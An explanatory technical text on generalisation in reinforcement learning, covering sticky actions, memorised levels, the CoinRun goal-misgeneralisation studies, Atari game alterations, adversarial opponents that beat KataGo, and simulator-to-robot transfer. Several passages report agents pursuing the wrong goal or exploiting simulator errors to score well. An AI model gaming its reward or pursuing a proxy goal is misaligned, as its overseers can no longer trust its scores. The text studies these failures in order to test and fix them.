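DQN can learn in a slightly unpredictable game, but those runs used sticky actions throughout training. The table therefore doesn't show how a DQN agent trained without sticky actions would perform when they were introduced. Hausknecht and Stone tested something closer to this in a 2015 experiment, which Machado and colleagues reproduce. Using a different learning method on 61 Atari games, Hausknecht and Stone found that agents relying on memorised moves did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the ordinary games but were more robust.

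A neural network can also come to depend on predictability without storing a list of moves. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined which parts of the screen influenced an agent playing *Pong*. As the ball approached, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle, and not on the ball. The researchers attribute this to the completely predictable movement of the ball and the opponent.

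Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Starting each game after a random pause has no effect in *Freeway*. The Brute still does well with random starting positions because everything after the start remains predictable. Replacing some actions with random ones can be too harsh. In *Q\*bert*, one wrong jump can send the player off the pyramid.

### Memorising the level

Sticky actions keep a memorised list of moves from working, but an agent can still memorise the level. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes, where the agents had to collect some objects and avoid others. On every set, agents reached the best possible training score. On new mazes, agents trained on only 10 did badly, and scores rose with the number of training mazes.

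The researchers then gave each object in the training mazes a 50% chance of having its reward reversed. The reversals stayed the same each time an agent returned to a maze, but they followed no pattern that would help in a new one. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the best possible training score, which they could have done only by memorising them.

Sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent this memorisation, nor did they reliably reveal it when added only during testing. An agent that has memorised a maze may know a good move for every square, so it recovers easily from a wrong step, but only in mazes it already knows.

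### Not knowing which world it is in

Training on a limited set of levels can also teach a policy to be too confident. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. With practice it can read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better. A new map still shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot can't be sure of reading it correctly.

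More generally, several possible worlds fit everything that the agent experienced in training, and in a new level it has to act without knowing which one is real. Ghosh and colleagues call this hidden uncertainty an *epistemic POMDP*. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) If the agent's initial probabilities for the possible worlds are right, a policy's expected return on new levels is

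J = Σ P(M | D) × J(M)

where M is a possible world, D is the training experience, P(M | D) is the probability of M given that experience, and J(M) is the policy's return in M. The policy with the best average may not be the best policy for any one of these worlds.

The paper's main example is a guessing game with pictures of clothes. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On those pictures, the best policy is to give the right answer every time. If the agent misreads a new picture, the policy gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

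Suppose a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. The policies below would make roughly these numbers of wrong guesses:

| Policy | If it is a shirt | If it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" 80% of the time | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" two-thirds of the time | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
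| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that remembers its guesses should work through the answers from the most to the least likely. An agent without memory should guess at random, but not in proportion to the probabilities. If it gives answer i with probability πᵢ, it makes 1/πᵢ − 1 wrong guesses on average when i is correct. If pᵢ is the probability that i is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is

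Σ pᵢ/πᵢ − 1

This is smallest when each πᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in a ratio of two to one, so the agent should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time.

In the experiment, the DQN agent did worse on new pictures than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and worse than one that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so maximizing the training score would not favor the better strategies. Hedging helps because the agent can guess again after a mistake. With only one guess per picture, always giving the most likely answer would be best.

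Hedging can also mean choosing an action that is never the best one. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each turn the agent can press either or neither. In one possible world, the left button earns 1 point and the right one loses 2. In the other, equally likely world, the buttons are reversed. Always pressing the same button loses half a point per turn on average, so an agent without memory should press neither, even though each world has a button that earns points. An agent with memory should press one to find out which world it is in, then keep pressing the button that earns points. Over ten turns, this earns 8.5 points on average. An agent trained in only one of these worlds would have no reason to learn to experiment.

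Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because an agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain. Suppose the exit from a maze lies after either ten left turns or ten right turns. An agent that doesn't know the direction should choose its first turn at random and then keep turning the same way. It will reach the exit half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the other nine junctions, it will reach the exit only 19% of the time.

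Ghosh and colleagues tried to account for this uncertainty by training four policies on overlapping samples of levels, penalising them for disagreeing and combining them. After training on 200 levels per game, the combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of an untrained policy, but the combined policy avoided this decline.

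Language models can repeat guesses in a similar way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with one attempt at each, then tested it with five. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Training it with several attempts, and telling it to "try again" after each mistake, raised its success rate over several attempts by up to 14%.

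The harm from ignoring evidence can grow quickly as tasks get longer. *ECHO* (2026) proves that for any number of steps d, there is a task in which an agent that updates its beliefs always succeeds, while an agent that never updates them succeeds with a probability of at most 2¹⁻ᵈ, or about 0.2% for ten steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, prove a similar result and note that standard training can reach its best score just by memorising answers. Both proofs rely on specially constructed tasks, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

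### Learning to doubt a rule

An agent may also need to decide when a familiar rule has stopped working. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this with a text puzzle in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside it. Normally the familiar tool, such as a key, works 80% of the time and the other, such as a hammer, does nothing. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works but the hammer does. After a failure, the agent learns only that nothing happened, which could mean bad luck or a changed lock.

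If v is the share of locks that have changed, the probability that this lock has changed after k failures of the key is

v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ]

When v is 5%, the probability that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, an agent using the key wins with probability 0.8 times the chance that the lock is normal, and an agent using the hammer wins if the lock has changed. The hammer is therefore better once the probability of a change passes 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. This happens after the second failure, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

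The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. A scripted player switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the calculated chance that the lock had changed, so the researchers knew exactly what habits the models should learn. They then continued training with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The probability of choosing the hammer over the key changed as follows:

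| Share of locks that change | Failures so far | Chance that this lock has changed | Hammer before GRPO | Hammer after GRPO | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the better choice in both directions, even though it could have made them more stubborn because the key wins most games. On new problems, it closed 74–95% of the gap between their original reward and the best possible reward.

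These models had already seen many examples of switching. The next test replaced most of the example games with ones in which the player kept using the key until it had failed four times. Nine of ten training runs with small groups learned to switch when the examples showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when the examples showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training kept rewarding the key, which cut the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

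In a game where the locks never change, using the hammer is never the better choice. Training in that game can't teach an agent when to switch to the hammer, however long the training lasts, and will tend to remove any habit of switching the agent already had.

### Counting the successes an agent needs

Learning to switch was nearly all or nothing. Out of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine tested rules, 138 learned it on none, and the other 19 learned it on some. In one run, the probability of switching on a rule rose by 93 percentage points although the agent had never tried the other tool on that rule during GRPO. The agent seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

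Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would learn this by counting groups. Since GRPO learns only from differences within a group, at least one attempt at a changed lock has to switch and win. If each attempt at problem i does so with probability qᵢ, and there are N attempts in a group, then

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

where the sum covers every group in the run. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. With 10, the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

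For example, suppose that 5% of locks have changed, that each attempt at a changed lock has a 1% chance of switching in time and winning, and that the team can afford 102,400 attempts. The curve that the researchers fitted to 400 runs gives these predictions:

| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 50 | 69% |
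| 64 | 80 | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 18 | 23% |

Larger groups waste successes, because a second success in the same group adds little. In the experiment, with the same number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

The count also shows that more training can help when the right action is rare. Repeating the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. For the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, four to eight times more training produced success in 15 of 20 runs, against a prediction of 15.1. Restarting from the original model used the budget poorly. Nine of ten trials succeeded with one long run, but only three of ten had any success when the same budget was split into eight short runs.

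The threshold of 35 successful groups applies to this puzzle and training method. Lower learning rates and a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the researchers studied one kind of changed rule. They tried the puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, a much larger public model, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough to test the threshold. The general idea is therefore more reliable than the exact number.

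### When training without noise works better

These results suggest that an agent should train with the surprises it will face, but noise can also interfere with learning. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compare training without noise before facing it to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They rebuilt *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout* as small grid games, with 60 variants in all. To add noise, they changed the probabilities of what happened next, which occasionally allowed events that the ordinary rules did not. They trained one agent in the ordinary game and another in the noisy one, then tested both in the noisy game. Most results are averages over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes.

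In several variants, agents trained without the added noise did better than agents trained with it. This happened at both noise levels, with two learning methods and with two ways of exploring. In a more meaningful change to *Pac-Man*, ghosts could teleport, and agents trained with ordinary ghosts again did better than agents trained with teleporting ones.

Bono and colleagues show the differences as learning curves and don't give an average gain in points. The differences they highlight are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents in each group, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to reach that level. The results are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

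No agent can do better on average in the noisy game than one that has learned the best possible policy for it, so the agents trained with noise must have fallen short of that policy. One likely reason is that the researchers drew new noise before each game, which left few lasting patterns in the noise for the agents to learn. The noise would still have made their value estimates less accurate, as the coin tosses did on the ten-square chain.

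The results also depended on where the agents explored. When both agents had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations, the one trained without noise did as well or better. It tended to do worse when they had explored different parts of the game. The paper gives correlations of 0.43 for *Pac-Man* and 0.26 for *Pong* between the difference in exploration and the advantage of training without noise. The finding implies negative correlations, so the positive signs may be a mistake. Either way, exploration explains only part of the difference in performance.

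The "noise-free" games weren't fully predictable. The ghosts in *Pac-Man* moved at random, and the agents had to react to them even without the added noise, so the experiment doesn't show that a fully predictable game would have prepared them just as well. Most of the agents also stored their estimates in tables, which is practical only for small games. In a longer version of the paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report consistent results for DQN, using 50 agents trained for 10,000 episodes.

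### Deciding whether to add noise

Noise in training helps when it gives the agent a reason to learn a skill it will need. With sticky actions, an agent does better if it watches the screen, and with changed locks, it does better if it doesn't assume that its key will work. Noise that leaves the best policy unchanged mostly makes that policy harder to find. Errors in the reward have the same effect and don't teach the agent to handle anything new.

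An easy way to check an environment is to record the actions from a successful episode and replay them without using any observations. If the replay scores about as well as the agent, the environment doesn't test whether the agent can react. On the board, replaying "right, right, stay" succeeds every time if every step works, but only a little more than half the time if one step in four fails.

The variation in training should match what will be unpredictable in use. Zhang and Vinyals' mazes suggest that an agent facing new levels needs more training levels, while sticky actions may not help it much. Domain randomisation applies the same idea by varying a simulator's physical properties. If the surprises don't change the best policy, training without them may be faster. But a team should first check that the agent has experienced the situations they lead to, by logging a trial in the noisy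 setting and counting how many of those situations never came up in training. The team can then use altered versions of the game to test whether the agent handles them.

Rare surprises are harder to train for. Suppose locks change only once in 1,000 games. With the budget from the earlier example and groups of 4, the team can expect about one successful group, which is far too few. Raising the rate to 5% in training gives about 50, but the agent then learns to switch after two failures. At the real rate, there is only a 2.4% chance after two failures that the lock has changed, and the agent should try the key five times before switching.

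The team could train with frequent changes until the agent has learned to switch, then continue at the real rate of change to correct the timing. The broken-key experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because training also made the models switch less when one failure wasn't enough evidence. But nobody there tried the two stages in sequence. At the real rate, an agent would hardly ever practise on a changed lock, so the team would need to keep testing whether it still switches after five failures.

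## Testing a policy by changing the game

A score in the training game can't show which of several possible rules a policy has learned. On the five-square board, swapping the ends separates "step right" from "step towards the winning square" in a single episode. The same method works on larger games, in this order:

1. Stop training, and score the policy on levels it has never seen, made in the same way as the training levels.
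2. Change one feature of the game at a time and keep everything else the same, so that the cause of any fall in the score is clear.
3. Include changes that make the game easier or shouldn't matter, such as removing an enemy or altering a colour. A lower score in a harder game may only mean that the game is harder.
4. Have people play both versions, to check that the change is as harmless as it looks.
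5. Watch what the agent does when it fails, and decide whether it has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong goal.
6. If the agent will face opponents, train one to beat it.

### Measuring the generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a policy's score on its training levels and its score on new levels of the same kind:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on held-out levels

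In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how well agents played unfamiliar levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game that can generate any number of levels. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach the only reward, a coin at the right end. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels without further training.

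After training on 500 levels, an agent with a small neural network solved 97.85% of those levels and 70.54% of new ones, a gap of 27.31 points. It failed about fourteen times as often on the new levels. With 16,000 training levels, the scores were 89.24% and 87.58%, a gap of 1.66 points. About a third of the reduction in the gap came from the lower training score. A policy that fails every level also has no gap, so a team should report both scores, not just the gap.

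The results also depended on the network:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

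The larger network brought the gap below 2 points with 4,000 levels, while the smaller one needed 16,000. In a maze game where the agent could see only the squares around it, the gap was still nearly 12 points at 16,000 levels and disappeared at 128,000. The number of levels needed depends on the network and the game.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to shrink the gap without adding levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than the standard ways of preventing memorisation. Sticky actions had not reliably prevented memorisation in Zhang and Vinyals' mazes, so the benefit of this kind of noise seems to depend on the game.

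Cobbe and others extended the approach to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers commonly train on the first 200 levels of each game and test on the full range, according to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the other games resemble CoinRun, 200 levels is far too few to close the gap between training and test scores, and the benchmark mainly compares how well methods generalize from too few levels. Procgen's levels vary, but each is fully predictable, so a good score on new levels is little evidence that an agent can handle chance events.

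The held-out set also needs to be large. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. With 100 test levels and a success rate of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 9 points, so a team couldn't distinguish a 2-point gap from no gap.

### The coin that moved

The same program generates the training levels and the held-out levels, so they share all its regularities. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end, so an agent could do perfectly on new levels while ignoring it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

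This failure can be hard to see from the success rate alone. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and even that improvement may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

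Testing an agent in one altered version of a game is rarely enough to establish what it has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right, or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through. This behaviour fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". But the network that estimated values during training gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so a team that inspected only those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

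Sometimes the training doesn't determine a right answer. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, which the training game didn't specify. The team should decide what counts as success before running the test.

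### Telling lost skill from a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a tester can identify it by sorting episodes into three outcomes. If the agent gets the coin, it has succeeded, though perhaps by luck. If it dies or gets stuck, it has lost some of its skill. If it misses the coin but reaches the end of the level, it has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal.

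A formal test checks whether the agent's path is better explained by seeking some goal or by following a fixed rule with no goal. If goal-seeking is the better explanation but the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where sorting the outcomes by hand is more useful.

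An agent that keeps dying needs practice in more varied levels, but one with the wrong goal may already have had plenty of variety and needs levels where the misleading cue no longer points to the real goal. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that a larger share reduced it further. This small share may have been enough partly because an agent running right often hits the moved coin by accident, so it gets plenty of rewards to learn from. The agents with the locked chests, by contrast, almost never tried the hammer.

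Training doesn't have to include coins in every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and could then handle coins anywhere else. A similar fix required more variation in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

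A cue can mislead an agent even if it never predicted reward perfectly. In one game, keys open chests, and only chests earn a reward. Agents were trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

### Making Atari games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied the third and fourth steps to Atari games. The games' code isn't public, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

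They tested six algorithms that learn from the screen: DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, i-DQN and MDQN. The agents had trained on the original games, usually for 200 million frames and with sticky actions. The researchers then tested them on 17 games and one to four variations of each, with no further training. These are some of the average scores, before and after the change, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

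| Game and change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 |
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 |
| *Boxing*: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
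| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | not tested | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 |
| *Star Gunner*: flying enemies don't move | 59,269 → 235,031 | 31,894 → 24,856 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | 55,411 → 68,684 | 63,181 → 190,569 |

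In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use that paddle's position as a shortcut for locating the ball. When the paddle stops moving, the shortcut fails, and five of the six agents go from winning to losing heavily. Images showing which parts of the screen influence a *Pong* agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be playing properly.

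The failure in *Kangaroo* looks more like the result of learning the wrong goal. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen. Removing the monkeys made the way to the baby safe, but the agents then scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues say the agents prioritized killing enemies over rescuing the baby. Some drop in score was inevitable without the points for punching monkeys, but the agents could still have earned points by collecting fruit and reaching the baby.

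For the human comparison, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with at least eight people per game. The paper gives the total number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11. They scored slightly lower in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars, and clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze.

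To compare the changes, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from every result, so a change of −100% means that the agent does no better than playing at random. IMPALA, which held up best of the six, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Its average over the full set of altered games was still above that of a human expert, because its original scores were so high.

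The study gives strong evidence that these agents rely on shortcuts, but its comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' policies were fixed, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. A fairer test would compare people's first attempts with the agents' scores, or let the agents train on the changed game too. All the algorithms except i-DQN date from 2015 to 2020, so the paper's title claims more about reinforcement learning in general than the experiment can support.

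### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A tester who changes colours and moves coins can find only the weaknesses they think to look for. Training an opponent automates the search. Weaknesses should be hard to find in Go, because its rules are fully known, its score is exact, and the best programs play far better than any person.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another opponent, using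 about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

The new opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations before each move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo simulated 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

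The opponent was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. An attacker therefore doesn't always need a copy of the program or the means to train against it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original opponent had lost all 50 test games against a new version of KataGo. After more training, however, the opponent won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching much further ahead than in the earlier test.

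Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained opponents:

- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, a new opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move and 27% at 65,536. The developer added positions from that attack as well, but another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536.
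- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier opponents, but the last one won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A separate opponent, with less than 5% of the program's training, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. An opponent won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations, so KataGo's type of network can't be the only cause.

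Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They also found an attack that didn't use rings. It made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

Defending against a known attack took fairly little computing power, so a test against old opponents can make a program look much safer than it is. After each repair, the team needs to train a new opponent, which can take far more computing power than the repair. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Both the defences and more searching made attacks harder. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether later versions still have the weakness. As of that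 version, nobody had shown a defence that held against a newly trained opponent.

### What people already know

One reply to these results is that people start with a large advantage. They know that a boxer who changes colour is still the same boxer and that it's safe to walk where nothing is attacking them. The Atari agents had to learn everything from the screen and the score. They also needed far more practice than people do, with 200 million frames of training, or about 39 days of continuous play.

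People and learning algorithms didn't start with the same information, which is a good objection to ranking them by intelligence. That difference matters much less to someone deciding whether to use a policy, because an agent that stops winning when its boxer turns red is unreliable whatever the explanation.

The evidence that missing knowledge causes the failures is mixed. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Knowing what the objects are therefore seems to help, but the agents also need to know how the objects behave.

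More varied training can sometimes take the place of prior knowledge. The CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin once 2% of the levels required it, without being told what a coin was. But KataGo trained on many ring positions and still lost to new variants that Tseng and colleagues describe as easy for people. A more direct test of the role of prior knowledge would be to give people a game with unfamiliar objects and physics, let them practise, and then change it. Language models start with a great deal of knowledge from text, but we need separate evidence on whether it helps them transfer skills from games.

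### What altered games can't test

All these tests keep the policy fixed, so they don't measure how well an agent learns from late or noisy feedback. An agent that passes every one might still learn nothing from a shop's quarterly profits. Nor does failing a test mean that the training feedback was poor, since KataGo had a serious weakness even though it received an accurate result after every training game.

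To test how feedback affects an agent, a team has to retrain it with delayed or inaccurate rewards and measure its performance with an exact score. The *Doom* experiments did this with delayed rewards and the Python experiments with inaccurate ones. A team can test late observations and late actions without retraining the agent, by adding those delays to the game.

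## Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical machine

When a tester alters a game, one feature changes and the tester knows which. Moving a policy from a simulator to a robot changes many features at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. The real motors may be weaker than the simulated ones, the sensors slower and the floor more slippery. Engineers who train robots in simulators therefore follow roughly this procedure:

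1. Measure the machine and put the measurements into the simulator.
2. Model its motors and delays, and check that the simulated parts move like the real ones.
3. Leave out sensor readings that the simulator can't reproduce.
4. Randomise whatever is still uncertain or changes with use.
5. Test the policy on the hardware.
6. Use recordings from those tests to correct the simulator, or train further on real data.

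### Measuring and modelling a walking robot

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to trot and gallop. They took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured each part, and found its centre of mass. Inertia, a body's resistance to turning, is hard to measure, so they estimated it from each part's shape and weight.

The simulator's built-in motor was unrealistic. It applied whatever force would bring the joint to its target by the end of the time step. A real controller can react only to the joint's current position, so settings that keep the simulated motor steady can make the real one oscillate. The researchers replaced it with the physics of an electric motor:

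torque = K × current

current = (V − K × speed) / R

Here V is the supply voltage, R is the motor's resistance and K is a constant from its data sheet. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so its torque falls as it speeds up. When the simulator used only these formulas, a controller that worked in simulation often let the real robot sink to the ground, because a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. The researchers replaced the first formula with a curve that also levels off. They then drove a real motor back and forth, and the simulated motor's movement matched it.

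To measure the delay, the researchers sent the motor a brief electrical pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 15–19 ms for the computer that ran the policy. At 150–200 decisions a second, that is about three steps, and a delay of that many steps badly hurt the simulated walker described earlier. The improved simulator stored past observations and gave the policy one whose age matched the measured delay.

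Many teams now train a small network to predict the torque a real motor will produce. *Walk These Ways* (2022) combines such a network with a constant 20 ms delay, measured on the robot. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes the same approach for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, and reports significant transfer problems before the motor network was added.

In the original simulator, Minitaur learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell over immediately. With the new motor and delay models, it learned to gallop, reaching 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the real robot. The trot, for which the researchers supplied a basic leg rhythm, reached 0.50 metres per second in simulation and 0.60 on the real robot.

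Tan and colleagues used the trot to test which parts of the training mattered. For each version of the training, they trained 100 controllers, chose the three with the best simulated scores and ran each three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the original simulator did well in simulation but badly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. Controllers trained without either the motor model or the delay model did not work on the robot.

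Choosing controllers by their simulated scores probably widened the gap somewhat. A controller can get a high score by trotting well or by exploiting an error in the simulator, and picking the top three of 100 favours both.

Controllers that received eight motor angles as well as four readings of the body's tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation than those that received only the four readings, but lower on the robot. The researchers think the extra readings gave the controllers more ways to depend on details that differ between the simulator and the robot.

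### Randomising what remains uncertain

Some properties can't be measured well, and others change from day to day. Domain randomisation deals with both by training the policy in many slightly different simulators. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average of R(π, λ), with λ drawn from P

where λ is a list of simulator settings such as mass, friction and delay, R(π, λ) is the policy's expected return under those settings, and P describes how often each setting comes up in training. Usually P draws each setting evenly from its own range. The formula has the same form as the one for unfamiliar game levels, except that here an engineer chooses the probabilities.

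Suppose a robot has to lift a cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) between two fingers. The cup slips unless each finger squeezes with a force of at least 1.5/μ newtons, where μ is the friction between finger and cup. The robot earns 1 for lifting the cup and loses 0.05 for each newton of squeeze. A policy that always uses the same force would learn the following:

| Friction in training | Learned force | Reward if real friction is 0.5 | Reward if real friction is 0.3 |
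|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 3.0 N | 0.85 | −0.15 (drops the cup) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.75 N | 0.81 | −0.19 (drops the cup) |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 6.1 N | 0.69 | 0.69 |

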